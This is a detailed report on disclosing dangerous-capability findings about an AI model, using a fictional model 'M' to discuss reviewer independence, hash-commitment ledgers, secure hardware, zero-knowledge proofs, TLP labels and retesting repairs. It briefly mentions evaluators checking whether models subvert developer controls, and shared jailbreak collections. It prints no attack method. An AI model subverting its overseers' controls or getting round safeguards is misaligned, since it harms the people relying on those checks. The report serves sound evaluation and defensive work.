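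OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November. One of them, Apollo Research, will send six people to work inside OpenAI for four months and assess whether its models try to subvert the company's controls. According to the terms quoted in thezvi's blog commentary *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, but may not do so simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

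Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions, so readers at least know that Apollo asked and OpenAI refused. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls such rights "meta-transparency" and describes them as an essential part of the pilot.

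Critics of the agreements were more concerned about access. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points out that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo on grounds of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property, and chooses which staff Apollo can speak to. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, complained in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access" in September. OpenAI replied that this kind of assessment has no standards yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors, and that they can ask to speak to other employees.

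The critics have a point, because the right to publish is less useful if the developer chooses what evidence reviewers see. In the Hugging Face investigation, METR and Redwood received a more complete set of transcripts only on their third visit, after they had pointed out gaps in the data. If they had stopped after the two days originally planned, they could have published everything they knew and still left out part of what happened.

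### When a reviewer helps and when trust only moves

A reviewer gives the software company a new reason to believe the institute only if the reviewer would have objected to a false report. Otherwise, the company has replaced one party it can't check with another. The table shows how much this matters, using the same 5% prior as before.

| Who stands behind the warning | Warns if the danger is real | Warns if it isn't | Chance of danger after a warning | Chance of danger after silence |
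|---|---|---|---|---|
| The institute alone | 90% | 20% | 19% | 0.7% |
| The institute and a reviewer who signs anything | 90% | 20% | 19% | 0.7% |
| The institute and an independent reviewer | 90% | 5% | 49% | 0.6% |
| The institute and a reviewer who hates to upset developers | 50% | 1% | 72% | 2.6% |

The company has to be fairly sure, though not certain, that the reviewer is independent. If it thinks there is an even chance that the reviewer would sign anything, the average false-warning rate is 12.5%, and a warning is about 27% likely to be genuine. The company should then monitor its agent rather than take the passwords away. A warning would justify taking them away only if the company put the chance that the reviewer would sign anything below about 14%.

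When a reviewer depends on developers for access, its warnings are more trustworthy than its reassurances. In the table, a warning from such a reviewer is the most believable, because the reviewer would have preferred not to give it. But when that reviewer stays silent, the danger is more than four times as likely as when an independent reviewer does. METR's account of its own incentives suggests that deployers should take criticism in voluntary reviews seriously and be more careful about relying on its absence.

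A reviewer who reads the records of M's nine successes can find out whether the institute described them honestly and whether its redactions were necessary. Repeating the attack would also show whether the test was sound, but the reviewer would need the method, and every extra person who knows it could leak it.

That risk is probably worth taking for M. Once the institute has drafted a warning, a reviewer who stops three-quarters of false warnings is worth about 189,000 euros to the company, using the original figures for a full year. If the reviewer has a 1% chance of leaking the method, and a leak of a working method would cost other firms 20 million euros, the expected cost is about 38,000 euros. A second reviewer would add the same risk of a leak but catch fewer new mistakes.

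The institute could test the reviewer instead of asking the company to trust the reviewer's reputation. It could occasionally send the reviewer a draft warning based on invented results, without saying which drafts are false, and later publish how many the reviewer caught. If the reviewer caught 11 out of 11, the company could be 95% confident that the reviewer misses less than a quarter of such drafts, the rate assumed in the example. The false drafts would have to be as convincing as real mistakes, and someone other than the institute should record the results.

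The institute should announce that a review has begun, let the reviewer state publicly if anything material is missing, and give neither itself nor M's developer a veto over that statement. If the reviewer then withdrew or refused to sign, the company would know, and could ask why before deciding whether to leave the passwords with its agent. A hash commitment could later prove that the reviewer and the institute had the same text, but not that the text was true.

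## Cryptographic ways to back a report whose details stay secret

The institute can't publish its full file on M until the developer repairs the model, and a sceptic could then suspect that somebody improved the file in the meantime. To remove that doubt, the institute publishes a hash commitment now, a short code that anyone can later use to check that the file hasn't changed.

### How a hash commitment works

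A hash function, H, turns a text of any length into a code of fixed length. The same text always gives the same code, a text that differs by one comma gives an unrelated code, and nobody knows a practical way to work backwards from the code to the text. To commit to a finding m, the institute picks a long random number r and publishes

c = H(m, r).

It keeps m and r secret. When the secrecy ends, it publishes both, and anyone can recompute the hash and compare it with c.

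A commitment is hiding if nobody can learn anything useful about m from c. It is binding if the sender can't produce a different finding m′ and a number r′ that give the same c, and so can't swap one finding for another.

The random number matters because many secrets are easy to guess. Suppose someone commits to a software flaw by hashing only the name of the project and the type of flaw. With 680 projects and 50 types, there are 34,000 possible descriptions. An attacker who computes a million hashes a second can check them all in about 0.03 seconds. If the sender includes a random 256-bit number r in the hash, the attacker would also have to guess r, which has about 10⁷⁷ possible values. Without r, M's score would be even easier to guess, because 20 attempts have only 21 possible results.

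The format also has to mark where m ends and r begins. If the institute joined them without a marker, it could commit to "9 of 20" and later claim that the text was "9 of 2" and the 0 was the start of the random number.

### Anthropic's ledger of software flaws

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, over 99% of the flaws it had found were still unpatched. Carlini and colleagues therefore published hashes of some of the reports and exploits, and promised to reveal each document within 135 days of reporting the flaw. They admitted that a hash proves nothing about the contents of a file, which "could be empty".

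In May, Anthropic started a public ledger that applies the same idea on a larger scale. Anthropic (2026) listed 7,349 entries on 2 November. Each entry reveals more as the finding moves through disclosure:

| Stage | What the public can see |
|---|---|
| Before Anthropic notifies the people who maintain the software | The hash and the date committed |
| After it sends them the report | Also the status, the severity ratings and the date of discovery |
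| After the disclosure window closes | Also the identifier, the project and the type of flaw, with the hashed file for checking |

Anthropic never removes a hash, even if it withdraws the finding. It doesn't explain this rule, but the ledger would be of little use without it, because a sender could commit to hundreds of guesses and delete the wrong ones. If Anthropic edits a finding's details, the new text has a new hash, so it adds a new entry and withdraws the old one. A withdrawal therefore doesn't always mean the finding was wrong.

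The hashed files don't seem to include a random number to prevent guessing. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) lists what goes into each file, including the project, the type of flaw, its location, a description and the steps to reproduce it, but the list has no random value. Most entries are probably safe, because nobody could guess several paragraphs of technical text word for word. But Anthropic records unknown fields as empty, and a file with many empty fields would be easier to guess.

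The identifier gives some protection, since it stays secret until the window closes. Identifiers such as ANT-2026-87DJGDRB end in eight characters that look random. If each character is one of 32 symbols, there are 32⁸, or about 1.1 trillion, possible endings. An attacker who had guessed everything else in a file could try them all in about 13 days at a million hashes a second, or 18 minutes at a billion. Anthropic could easily add a proper random value, which would protect every entry, however short.

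The dates are weaker evidence than the hashes. The "date committed" comes from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day Anthropic computed or published the hash. An outsider can be sure only that a text existed by the time somebody outside the company saw its hash. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), a message sent to a security mailing list on 23 May, quotes the ledger's first totals, 1,596 flaws in 281 projects. This outside record dates those totals but not the individual hashes. Anthropic also publishes one checksum for each version of the ledger's data, so an outsider who saved the checksum could later detect any change to that version.

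### What the critics asked for

In its April announcement, Anthropic claimed that its model had found thousands of serious flaws, but it described only a few. Bruce Schneier and David Lie called this "a highlight reel of spectacular successes" in *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, published on Schneier on Security. Anthropic had reported that human reviewers agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of 198 cases, but it hadn't said how often the model flagged code that was fine. Schneier and Lie argued that without that rate, nobody could tell whether the published examples were typical.

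Tom's Hardware objected in *Anthropic's Claude Mythos isn't a sentient super-hacker, it's a sales pitch* that the "thousands" rested on those 198 reviews. The blog flyingpenguin pointed out in a scathing post, *The Boy That Cried Mythos*, that the cyber section of the model's 244-page technical report contained no count of newly discovered flaws and no false-positive rate. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute also wanted a comparison with existing automated tools.

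The hashes couldn't answer any of this, because a hash has no error rate. Anthropic answered part of it by publishing counts next to the ledger:

| Findings on 2 November 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Candidates that Claude models produced | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Judged valid by those firms | 6,009 (94.2%) |
| Reported to maintainers after outside review | 1,862 |
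| Reported directly, without outside review | 3,225 |
| Total reported | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

These figures rebut much of the objection about false alarms. The early severity figure also held up in a much larger sample, where the firms agreed exactly with Claude's rating in 88.0% of 1,868 cases.

The 629 patches are the best evidence in the table, because the people who changed the code don't work for Anthropic. They amount to only 12% of the reported findings, but the unpatched findings may still be real, since patches take time and many projects have more reports than they can handle.

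### What remains unverified

The 94.2% applies only to the findings that the firms reviewed. Anthropic says it gives priority to critical and serious findings, so the reviewed ones aren't a random sample. If the other 31,590 candidates were all false, 16% of all candidates would be valid, and if they were all real, 99% would be. Reviewing a random sample of a few hundred would greatly narrow that range.

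The "valid" category is also generous, since it includes flaws that someone had already reported and flaws that the maintainers probably won't fix. The firms had not checked 63% of the findings that Anthropic reported to maintainers, and Anthropic warns that these may include false positives.

The firms work for Anthropic, and their severity ratings are closer to Claude's than the maintainers' are. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared the ratings in late August for a company that sells data on software flaws. Among entries with both ratings, Claude rated 91.5% of the flaws critical or high, while maintainers rated only 51.3% that severe. Anthropic says maintainers often apply project-specific rules that Claude can't see, which could explain some of the gap. A deployer should still rely more on the maintainers' ratings for the software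 it uses.

Garrity also found that Anthropic's summary listed 421 patched findings when the ledger showed 202. He doubted the rate of valid findings, then 91.4%, partly because the ledger had more withdrawn and duplicate entries than fixed ones. The patch-count mismatch is a fair criticism, but the withdrawals are weaker evidence because some may only reflect edits.

In November, three of Anthropic's totals fell. Anthropic explained that many reported findings were duplicates of its other findings, and that it had stopped counting them. Permanent entries make a correction like this easier to follow, because the duplicates are still in the ledger under their old hashes. But nobody outside the company can check an unrevealed entry or know how many flaws the models missed, and the dashboard still has no comparison with older tools.

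### What a commitment can't prove

A commitment shows that a text existed by a certain date and hasn't changed since, but not that the text is true. The institute could commit to "9 of 20" in good faith and be wrong.

A dishonest sender can also commit to many texts and reveal only the one that turns out to be right. The institute could commit to 21 reports on M, one for each possible score from 0 to 20, wait until somebody else had measured the true score, and then open only the matching report. The defence is a complete, numbered list of commitments with exactly one entry for each test, so that readers can ask about every entry that stays closed.

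These limits make a commitment much less valuable to the software company than a good reviewer. In the earlier example, a false-warning rate of 20% left a warning only 19% likely to be genuine. Suppose 2 of those 20 percentage points came from reports that the institute altered afterwards and 18 from honest mistakes. If commitments prevented all the alterations, the chance that a warning is genuine would be

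0.045 / (0.045 + 0.95 × 0.18) ≈ 21%.

An independent reviewer raised it to 49%. Commitments are still worth using because they take almost no effort and make it harder for the institute to tell the reviewer one thing and the company another.

### A ledger for dangerous capabilities

Anthropic hashes each finding as a single file, so it has to publish the steps for reproducing a flaw if it wants readers to check anything else in the file. That is acceptable once a patch exists. For M, the institute would want to reveal the scores long before the method, so it should commit to each fact separately. With ten facts, it would compute

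cᵢ = H(mᵢ, rᵢ) for each fact, and C = H(c₁, c₂, …, c₁₀),

and publish only C. It would send the software company the four facts cleared for it, their four random numbers and the other six codes. The company could then recompute C. It would learn nothing about the method, but it would know that the institute can't later give the reviewer or the public a different score under the same entry.

Each fact needs its own random number. If the institute used the same r for every fact, the company could use it to test guesses about the six facts it isn't supposed to know.

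Deciding when the secrecy ends is harder. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* covers software flaws, where a patch provides a natural end, but even there the date can be unclear. Garrity (2026), in *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, found that the policy mentioned a 90-day limit, a 45-day wait after a patch, 14-day extensions and further exceptions. On 9 June, ten findings were past the 90 days and still secret.

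A dangerous capability may never get a repair, especially if the model's weights are public. The institute could instead tie each disclosure to an event:

| Event | What the institute publishes |
|---|---|
| It is about to run a test | A commitment to the plan, including the number of attempts |
| The test ends | A commitment to the results, whatever they are |
| The developer repairs the model or withdraws it | The scores, the effort and the affected versions |
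| The method no longer works on any model in use | The method |
| A year passes with something still secret | A reviewer's statement that the file matches its hash, and the reason for keeping it secret |

The institute should make an entry for every test, including those that find nothing, so that a new entry doesn't reveal the result. This also prevents the institute from hiding results it doesn't like.

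In the middle stage, the institute should reveal less than Anthropic does, keeping the severity secret until the repair. A rating of "high" reveals little when it could belong to any of 680 projects. If the institute tests only a dozen models, attackers would learn from the same rating that one of the twelve is worth their time.

For an open-weight model, the yearly review may be the only disclosure for a long time. The reviewer would receive the file and the random numbers, recompute the hash, and check that the file matches what the institute told deployers. Readers would still have to trust the reviewer about the contents, but the institute couldn't quietly replace the file between reviews.

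### Hashed answers

A ledger protects the record of a finished test, but the evaluator and the developer also have secrets to keep from each other during a test. Bucknall and colleagues argue that neither current nor proposed practices for external evaluation protect both sides well enough, and that what evaluators need to hide has received particularly little attention.

*Hashmarks* (2023) proposes a benchmark that hides its correct answers. In its simplest form, the procedure has three steps:

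1. An expert writes a question and publishes it with a hash of the correct answer.
2. The developer puts the question to its model and hashes the model's answer.
3. If the hashes match, the model was right.

The developer can test its model on a sensitive subject without receiving an answer sheet that would be dangerous if it leaked. The computation required is tiny and doesn't depend on the size of the model.

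However, everyone can see the question, which may be hazardous or end up in training data. The answer has to match exactly, so a model that gives the right answer in different words scores zero. Anyone can also guess at the answer. A random number can't stay secret here, since the developer needs it to check its model. The author can choose a slow hash function, but if each guess took a second, trying 34,000 possible answers would take only about nine and a half hours. *Hashmarks* concludes that the balance between checking knowledge and preventing people from acquiring it is imperfect.

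Hashing works better for M's test than for a quiz, because the evaluator can choose an answer that nobody could guess. The evaluator could place a random 128-bit string on the target machine and publish the string's hash beforehand. If M returned the string, anyone could check it against the hash without learning how M got it. Observers would still have to trust that the evaluator hadn't given M the string and that M could reach it only by breaking in.

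### Secure hardware

Some processors can run a program in a sealed area of memory that even the machine's owner can't read. They can also produce a signed statement, called an attestation, of which program they loaded. An evaluator and a developer could use this to run a test together:

1. They agree on the program that will run the model and score the test, and both inspect it.
2. The processor loads the program, hashes it and signs the hash with a key that the manufacturer built in.
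3. Both sides check the signature. The developer then sends in the encrypted weights, and the evaluator sends in the encrypted test.
4. The program runs the test and releases only the score, with a signed statement that includes hashes of the weights and the test.

Neither side sees the other's secret, and a deployer can check the signature on the score. Because the score has only 21 possible values, it reveals at most log₂ 21 ≈ 4.4 bits of information, whereas a full record of the attempts could reveal the entire method.

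The processor runs the model as usual, so the extra computing should be modest. Setting up the test will probably cost more, especially for an agent, because the whole simulated network would have to run inside the sealed area. Otherwise the developer might see the attack as it passed between the model and the network. Nobody could check the records for false successes unless the two sides agreed to let a reviewer read them.

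A deployer would have to trust the manufacturer, the machine's physical security and the program that both sides inspected. It would also have to trust that the tested weights are those of M, the model it rents, because it can't hash weights that stay on the developer's servers. To let customers check this, the developer would need to run the commercial service on attested hardware too and show them the same hash.

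### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that a statement is true without revealing why. For an AI model, the statement could be "the model with this hash gave this answer to this question". The procedure would be roughly as follows:

1. The developer publishes a commitment to the model's weights.
2. It runs the model and records the calculation as a very large set of equations.
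3. It computes a short proof that it knows weights that satisfy the equations and match the commitment.
4. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the weights.

The deployer now has to trust only the mathematics and the software that implements it, instead of a chip maker. However, producing a proof takes far more computing than running the model.

Suppose, for illustration, that a machine needed one second to prove each token. A quiz with 1,000 answers of 500 tokens each would take about six days. One attempt at a cyber task with AISI's budget of 50 million tokens would take about 19 months, and 20 attempts would take almost 32 years. Dividing the work among many machines would shorten the wait, but the developer would still have to pay for the same total machine time. On these assumptions, proofs are practical for short quizzes but not for the long agent tests that matter most for M.

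Because a model's output is usually partly random, a developer could also run a test many times and prove only the result it liked. To prevent this, the two sides would have to fix the random choices in advance and agree on the number of attempts.

In its ordinary form, this kind of proof doesn't provide mutual privacy either. Whoever computes the proof must know all the inputs, so the developer would see the evaluator's questions. Other cryptographic methods let two parties compute something together without seeing each other's inputs, but these add even more work.

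In principle, a zero-knowledge proof could still give the software company the evidence it wants. It would show, without revealing the requests, that some series of them makes M break into the test network. Someone who finds a flaw in public software has both the code and the exploit, and could try to produce such a proof alone. The evaluator can't do this for M because it has the requests but not the weights. Only the developer will have both, once it receives the method so that it can repair M, and it has little reason to spend a large sum proving that its own model is dangerous.

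## Delivering the report, retesting and correcting it

The institute has a report on M that the software company can use, and now has to get it to someone who can set up monitoring. It could write to the company directly, ask other government bodies to brief deployers, or work through an industry forum or a sector's information-sharing centre.

Direct notice is the quickest method, and it lets the institute choose who reads the report. But the institute would have trouble finding the deployers, because M's developer has the customer list. The developer could forward the warning, but it might soften or delay a message that costs it sales. The institute should therefore write the text, ask the developer to send it on unchanged, and ask how many customers replied. The warning would still miss firms that rent M through a reseller.

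### How governments warned banks about Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell warned the heads of five large banks about it in person. Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) cites unnamed sources who said the aim was to make sure banks knew about the risks and were taking precautions. Kevin Hassett, a White House economic adviser, confirmed the meeting on television, according to Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026). The officials warned the banks mainly as possible victims rather than as deployers, but delivering a warning to deployers poses much the same problem.

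Ovais Rehman Shah, a master's student at Cornell Law School, criticises the meeting in Notice & Comment's *A Procedural Framework for Frontier-AI Cyber Risk Convenings*. He says it produced no written record and the banks left without knowing what the officials expected of them. If a bank later suffered a break-in, investors could argue that it had ignored a warning, and neither side could show what the warning was. Shah wants agencies to send everyone at such a meeting a confidential written summary, which each bank would pass to its board's risk committee.

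Officials may prefer to leave no record, because courts can demand one and it limits what the officials can do later. Shah replies that the banks' lawyers are already writing their own versions, which the agencies can't correct. A written warning also helps preserve technical details. A chief executive who hears the warning has to repeat it to engineers, and can easily leave out conditions such as "only if the model can run commands".

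On 29 April, Canada's banking regulator emailed its warning to the chief technology, information security and risk officers of banks and insurers, who were better placed to act than chief executives. Reuters obtained a partly redacted copy through an access-to-information request and described it in *Canada regulator cited Anthropic's Claude Mythos in warning to banks*. The regulator posted a public bulletin on 13 July, after Reuters had sent it questions. A government body should therefore expect journalists to ask for its notices, and decide in advance which sentences it could release.

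Early notice can also give some firms an advantage. According to CNA's *Banking industry scrambles for Anthropic's Mythos as global regulators review risks*, several US banks had access to Mythos by 20 April, while senior sources in Europe knew of no European financial institution with access. Some banks without it asked whether JPMorgan, an early partner, had gained an advantage. If a competitor of the software company also runs an agent on M, the institute should warn both on the same day.

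No US guidance on such briefings seems to have followed. FedScoop's *Financial regulators defend cyber practices as AI attacks escalate* reports that, at a House hearing in December, the Federal Reserve's Michelle Bowman said the Fed works "very closely" with the financial sector on using AI models to find and patch flaws.

### What the Frontier Model Forum's members share

The Frontier Model Forum's six member companies agreed in March 2025 to share information about AI risks. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists three kinds:

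- vulnerabilities, such as ways to get round a model's safeguards
- threats, such as people who may be trying to steal or manipulate a model
- "capabilities of concern", such as help with weapons or cyberattacks

Members may use what they receive only for safety and security. The Frontier Model Forum lists nine permitted uses, including evaluations, safeguards and incident planning.

The finding on M would count as a capability of concern, and the method as a vulnerability. If M's developer were a member, it could use the agreement to let the other five members check whether the method works on their models too.

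In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported that members had shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks (requests that get round safeguards) and safety protocols, and that this had helped them make their models safer. But it gave no numbers and didn't name a flaw that anyone had fixed as a result, so outsiders can't judge how much the agreement has achieved.

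Most deployers, including the software company and the hospital, are outside the agreement. The Forum plans to try sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier AI companies. Two members, Amazon and Microsoft, also rent out other developers' models, so some of their customers may get better safeguards without hearing about the finding that prompted them.

### Sector centres and Gold Eagle

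Many industries have an information-sharing and analysis centre (ISAC), through which firms exchange warnings about attacks. A health-sector ISAC would be a good way to reach the hospital, because it knows who handles security at hospitals and could turn the institute's warning into advice about settings, though it probably couldn't judge whether the finding about M was sound.

The US government has been planning an information-sharing centre for AI since July 2025, when its AI Action Plan gave the job to the Department of Homeland Security and two other bodies, according to Cybersecurity Dive. In February 2026 an official at CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, said talks were continuing and he didn't know when they would finish (Nextgov, *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says*, 2026). The government doesn't seem to have announced a launch since. A separate body has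 used the name AI-ISAC since October 2025, so a deployer that receives a message from "the AI-ISAC" should check who sent it.

In July 2026 the White House launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse managed by the Treasury. CyberScoop's *White House details ‘Gold Eagle’ clearinghouse for AI cyber threats* describes it as a platform that receives reports of software flaws found with AI and helps decide which to patch first. *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* (Gold, 2026) reports that officials wouldn't name the companies taking part. *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) quotes experts who thought the government's promises were overblown but that the programme could help organisations set priorities. Gold Eagle isn't an obvious place to report M, because the danger is what M can do, and there may be no flawed software to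 patch.

Legal risk discourages companies from using these channels. *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub* (Pape, 2026) reports a cybersecurity lawyer's warning that a bank that reports its vulnerabilities to Gold Eagle could face regulators or lawsuits. A 2015 US law protects companies from liability for some kinds of sharing, but *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (EconoTimes, 2026) noted in November that the law was due to lapse on 11 December. The law covers threat indicators and defensive measures, and a finding about a model's capability might not count as either.

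For M, the institute should contact the software company directly, because the company needs a report that few others should see. Sector centres can distribute the public version to many more firms after the repair.

### What a label can enforce

The institute also has to tell the company who else may read the report. Security teams usually do this with the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of labels maintained by FIRST, an international association of incident-response teams. CISA's *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) Definitions and Usage* explains the labels, and the table applies them to M.

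| Label | Who may see the report | What it would mean for M |
|---|---|---|
| TLP:RED | Only the people who received it | The manager couldn't show it to the engineers who would watch the agent |
| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organisation who need to know | The engineers could read it, but the clients couldn't |
| TLP:AMBER | Also the organisation's clients who need to know | The 40 clients could take their own precautions |
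| TLP:GREEN | The recipient's wider community | Other firms that run agents could read it, which is too many before the repair |
| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone | Suitable for the public version after the repair |

TLP:AMBER+STRICT is the best choice for M. TLP:AMBER would let the company share the report with its 40 clients. If the company and each client had an independent 1% chance of leaking it, sharing it with all of them would raise the chance of at least one leak from 1% to 1 − 0.99⁴¹, or about 34%. FIRST's *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)* requires recipients to get the source's explicit permission before sharing more widely than the label allows, so the company can ask the institute for a shorter notice for clients.

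"Need to know" lets the recipient decide who qualifies, and a nervous manager may include everyone. The institute can avoid this by naming who may see the report, for example the head of security and two engineers. FIRST lets the source add restrictions like this, and recipients must follow them.

Officials need to take particular care to state the TLP label in spoken briefings. According to CISA's *TLP 2.0 Fact Sheet*, listeners should assume that information is TLP:CLEAR if the speaker doesn't give a label, so an official who forgets it allows everyone in the room to repeat the warning.

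The labels aren't legally binding, as the White House's *Federal Government Use of TLP* (2024) acknowledges. A recipient who ignores one may lose the source's trust and future warnings, but the label alone gives the source no right to compensation. FS-ISAC, the financial sector's information-sharing centre, has written the protocol into its operating rules, according to its *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) Designations*, so it can presumably discipline members that break them. A confidentiality contract gives the institute a claim for damages, although a small company could not pay for 20 million euros of harm.

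Marked copies help trace a leak. The institute could choose six places in the report where two wordings mean the same thing, such as "three weeks" and "21 days", and give each recipient a different combination, which would allow 2⁶ = 64 distinguishable copies. But the marks disappear if someone retells the report in their own words, and two recipients who compare copies can find the places that differ. A mark also can't show whether an employee leaked the report or a thief took it from the company's email.

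### Who should hear first

The institute should tell M's developer first, because only the developer can repair the model. It should next tell deployers that can reduce the danger, then trusted networks such as other developers, and finally the public.

The institute should tell deployers without waiting for the repair. It can do so once the developer has confirmed that it has the method, or after two working days without a reply, as long as the report has passed its leak test. It can tell trusted networks a week later, when the deployers have had time to act, and should normally tell the public after the repair has passed a retest. If anyone uses the attack, or the method leaks, the institute should tell every affected deployer at once.

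People who find software flaws often set a deadline, commonly 90 days, after which they publish the details even if nobody has fixed the flaw. The deadline gives the software's maker a reason to hurry, and users can often protect themselves by turning off the faulty feature until there is a fix. Publishing the method for M on a fixed date would be more dangerous, because many deployers could do little except monitor their products or take them offline.

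A rule that ties publication only to the repair has the opposite fault, because a developer that never repairs the model can keep the finding secret forever. The Forum's biological reporting scheme avoids this by allowing wider release after a repair or after a set time, such as 12 months. For M, 12 months is probably too long. Even with monitoring in place, each extra month without a repair costs the software company at least 150,000 euros (about 133,000 in expected losses and 17,000 in staff time), so a repair after 12 months instead of three would cost it at least 1.35 million euros more.

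The institute could give the developer six months to repair M, then publish only part of the finding if M remained unrepaired. It would name M, give the scores and recommend precautions, but keep the method secret. The risk of losing customers would still give the developer a reason to hurry. Attackers would also learn from the announcement that M is worth trying, so the institute should allow one short extension if a retest shows that a repair is nearly ready.

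### When nobody can recall the model

If M's weights were public, attackers could keep using the old version after a repair, so the institute would gain little by waiting for the repair before naming M.

A short wait would still make sense, because it would give companies that host M time to add filters or switch to the new version. Likely victims also need notice, even if they have never used M, since the hosts can't stop someone who runs a private copy. The institute could give both groups 30 days' notice and then publish the model's name and the precautions. It should keep the method secret as long as the old version remains useful to attackers, subject to the yearly review.

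Before it publishes the weights, the developer has a much better chance of controlling who is notified first. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to a limited group of organisations so that they could fix their software first. Republic World's *Treasury, Fed Warn Bank CEOs of Cyber Threats from Anthropic’s Mythos AI* reports that, according to a source who spoke to Reuters, the company had also briefed senior officials and key industry stakeholders before that release. A developer of an open-weight model could do the same, but only before the first download.

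### Answering questions without the method

The institute should ask the software company to acknowledge the report within two working days and name the person responsible for it. If nobody replies, the institute should phone.

The company will probably have questions, and even one-word answers can give the method away. If 200 approaches are equally likely, eight well-chosen yes-or-no questions are enough to identify the right one, because 2⁸ = 256. The institute should record every answer it gives to any recipient and, before giving another, check what all the answers would reveal together.

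Answering questions about the company's product is safer than answering questions about the attack. The company might ask, "Would our alarm go off in time?" The evaluator could attack a copy of the agent on the evaluator's own machines and report only whether the alarm went off in time. The company would then get most of what it wanted the method for. It shouldn't receive the test logs, since they would show how the attack works.

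### Retesting the repair

Someone who knows the elicitation method has to test the fix on the version that customers will get. In April 2026, AISI could not verify that GPT-5.5's final safeguards worked, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026).

M's evaluator should repeat the original attack and then try to adapt it. Repeating old requests, as OpenAI did after the GAO study, is only the first half of the test. The developer shouldn't see the new variants beforehand, because it could then block only those.

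Twenty failures in a row would show that the repair had helped, but not that M was safe. If M still succeeded 45% of the time, the chance of 20 straight failures would be less than 1 in 100,000. But a true success rate of 14% would still produce 20 failures about 5% of the time, and with a 14% success rate, an attacker who made ten independent attempts would have a 78% chance of succeeding at least once. As in the leak test, ruling out a rate above 5% would take 59 failures in a row, and the result would hold only for the kinds of attack the evaluator had tried.

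Every warning should have an expiry date, so that deployers don't keep taking precautions against a danger that has passed. On that date, the institute should renew, correct or withdraw the warning. If the evaluator hasn't retested M by then, the institute should tell deployers so, because they might otherwise think the warning expired because the danger had passed.

Corrections have to reach everyone who received the original warning. The institute should keep a list of recipients and ask them to tell it who they forward the warning to. Otherwise a client that received a forwarded copy might still be avoiding M a year after the repair.

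### M from first test to yearly review

The dates below are as fictional as the rest of the case.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 February 2027 | The evaluator publishes a hash commitment to its test plan and starts work |
| 24 February | The evaluator finishes its 20 attempts, commits to the results, and gives the developer the method and the institute its findings |
| 26 February | The developer confirms receipt and expects to repair M by 8 June |
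| 8 March | After a leak test and an outside review, the institute phones the software company and sends the report as TLP:AMBER+STRICT, with an expiry date of 15 June |
| 10 March | The company acknowledges the report, names the person responsible and starts monitoring its agent |
| 15 March | The institute tells trusted networks that one current model does far better than its published results suggest |
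| 8 June | The developer repairs M and withdraws the old version |
| 11 June | The original attack fails, but a variant succeeds in 2 of 20 attempts. The institute corrects the warning and extends it to 16 July |
| 25 June | The developer makes a second repair |
| 9 July | The evaluator has made 59 attempts without success, including new variants |
| 12 July | The institute withdraws the warning, and the company stops its extra monitoring |
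| 19 July | The institute publishes the scores, the effort and the affected versions, but not the method |
| 24 February 2028 | A reviewer checks that the secret file still matches its hash and whether the method still needs protection |

On 11 June the company has to decide whether to keep monitoring. A success rate of 10% instead of 45% cuts the potential loss to less than a quarter. If the institute is 80% likely to be right, as the company estimates, another month of monitoring would avert an expected loss of about 30,000 euros and cost about 17,000, so the company should continue. Stopping when the developer announced the first repair would have left the company's clients exposed to the variant.

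If the developer hadn't repaired M by 8 September, six months after the company received the report, the institute would have named M anyway.

### How delivery can fail

| Failure | Signs | What the institute should do |
|---|---|---|
| No action | Nobody acknowledges the report, or the company replies but names nobody responsible | Phone someone more senior and ask which precaution the company has chosen |
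| Panic | Companies shut down products that don't let M run commands, or clients cancel contracts over a rumour | Repeat which products are affected and which cheaper precautions work |
| Leak | Phrases from the report appear online, or the developer's logs show a sudden rise in similar attacks | Warn every affected deployer at once and use the marked copies to look for the source |
| Stale finding | The expiry date has passed, or the developer has changed M since the last test | Arrange a retest, and tell deployers that nobody has checked the current version |
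| Fix claimed but untested | The developer announces a repair, but the evaluator hasn't tried it or has only repeated the old attack | Keep the warning in force until the evaluator has tried new variants |
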